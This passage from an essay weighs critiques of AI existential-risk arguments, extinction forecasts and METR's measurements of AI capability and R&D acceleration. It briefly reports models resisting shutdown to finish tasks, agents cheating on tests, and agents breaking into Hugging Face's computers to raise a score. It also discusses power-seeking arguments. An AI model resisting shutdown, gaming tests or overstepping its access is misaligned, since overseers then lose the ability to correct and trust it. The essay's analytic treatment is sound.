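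They also objected to experiments that give a model conflicting instructions. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes finish the task instead of shutting down. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They added that most of the researchers belonged to a close-knit community that already expected superintelligence soon, and that none of the main studies seemed to have passed peer review.

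These criticisms are fair, and Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, including an Anthropic study with a well-designed control condition. Some later evidence meets their standards. Vaid's experiments on cheating had control groups and plans registered in advance, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 were not in a fictional scenario. But in both cases the agents were trying to pass a test or raise a score. This is good evidence that capable systems pursue badly specified goals in harmful ways, but much weaker evidence that they have the hidden, lasting goals that "scheming" suggests.

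Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a probability can come from past cases, a reliable theory or somebody's judgement, and that extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory. That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction by AI before 2100, while the median among forecasters with excellent track records was 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. The organisers' detailed records of their reasoning contained mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

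This is a strong case against basing laws on a figure such as the surveys' 5 per cent. It doesn't affect Russell's argument about objectives, which contains no number. It also applies to reassuring forecasts, since the AAAI panel of 2009 had no past cases or reliable theory either when it called loss of control unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside the possibility that forecasts are too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a sound principle for governments, but a company that builds a dangerous machine also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

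The two also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if the risk was so uncertain. This objection doesn't apply to their more cautious recommendation that governments choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The commenter reasonably added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

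In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attacks all of "speculative AI" as a mixture of science fiction, religious longing and business interest. He rightly objects that writers on alignment often treat human values as if everyone shared them, and that some proposed remedies are alarming in themselves. In 2019, for example, Bostrom discussed a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones so that the authorities could prevent catastrophes. Grba is less convincing on the central argument for long-term risk. He sees no reason why software would make domination its "ultimate purpose", but Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine would seek power as a means to some other purpose.

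In a note, Grba warns readers not to confuse existential risk studies with AI safety research, which he describes as work on the present problems of controlling AI systems. A critic who considers existential risk studies close to pseudoscience can thus accept AI safety as ordinary research, even though people from existential risk studies helped found it. The boundary remains, but technical work on control now falls on the respectable side.

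### The newest measurements of capability

The 2009 panel was reassured mainly by slow progress, so recent progress bears directly on its judgement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated that this horizon was doubling every seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's widely shared chart showed it doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

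Statisticians and critics have examined this measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons might be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the rapid trend is more certain than any model's exact horizon.

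Ramez Naam, who had questioned Hawking's and Musk's expertise in 2015, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

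METR's staff found a similar weakness when they asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the results useful. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading agents. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI can already run a research programme alone, but a weaker reason for long-term comfort, because in 2009 AI was far from designing such tests or producing research papers.

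AI may nevertheless be speeding up its own development. METR had unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The panel had doubted that anything like an intelligence explosion would happen. The doubling is the first measured sign of the process Good described, though it is far from an explosion.

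Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because a company has commercial reasons to keep the evidence secret, the public now has to take part of the case for concern on trust, just as it had to take the scientists' comfort on trust in 2009, when they published so few of their reasons.
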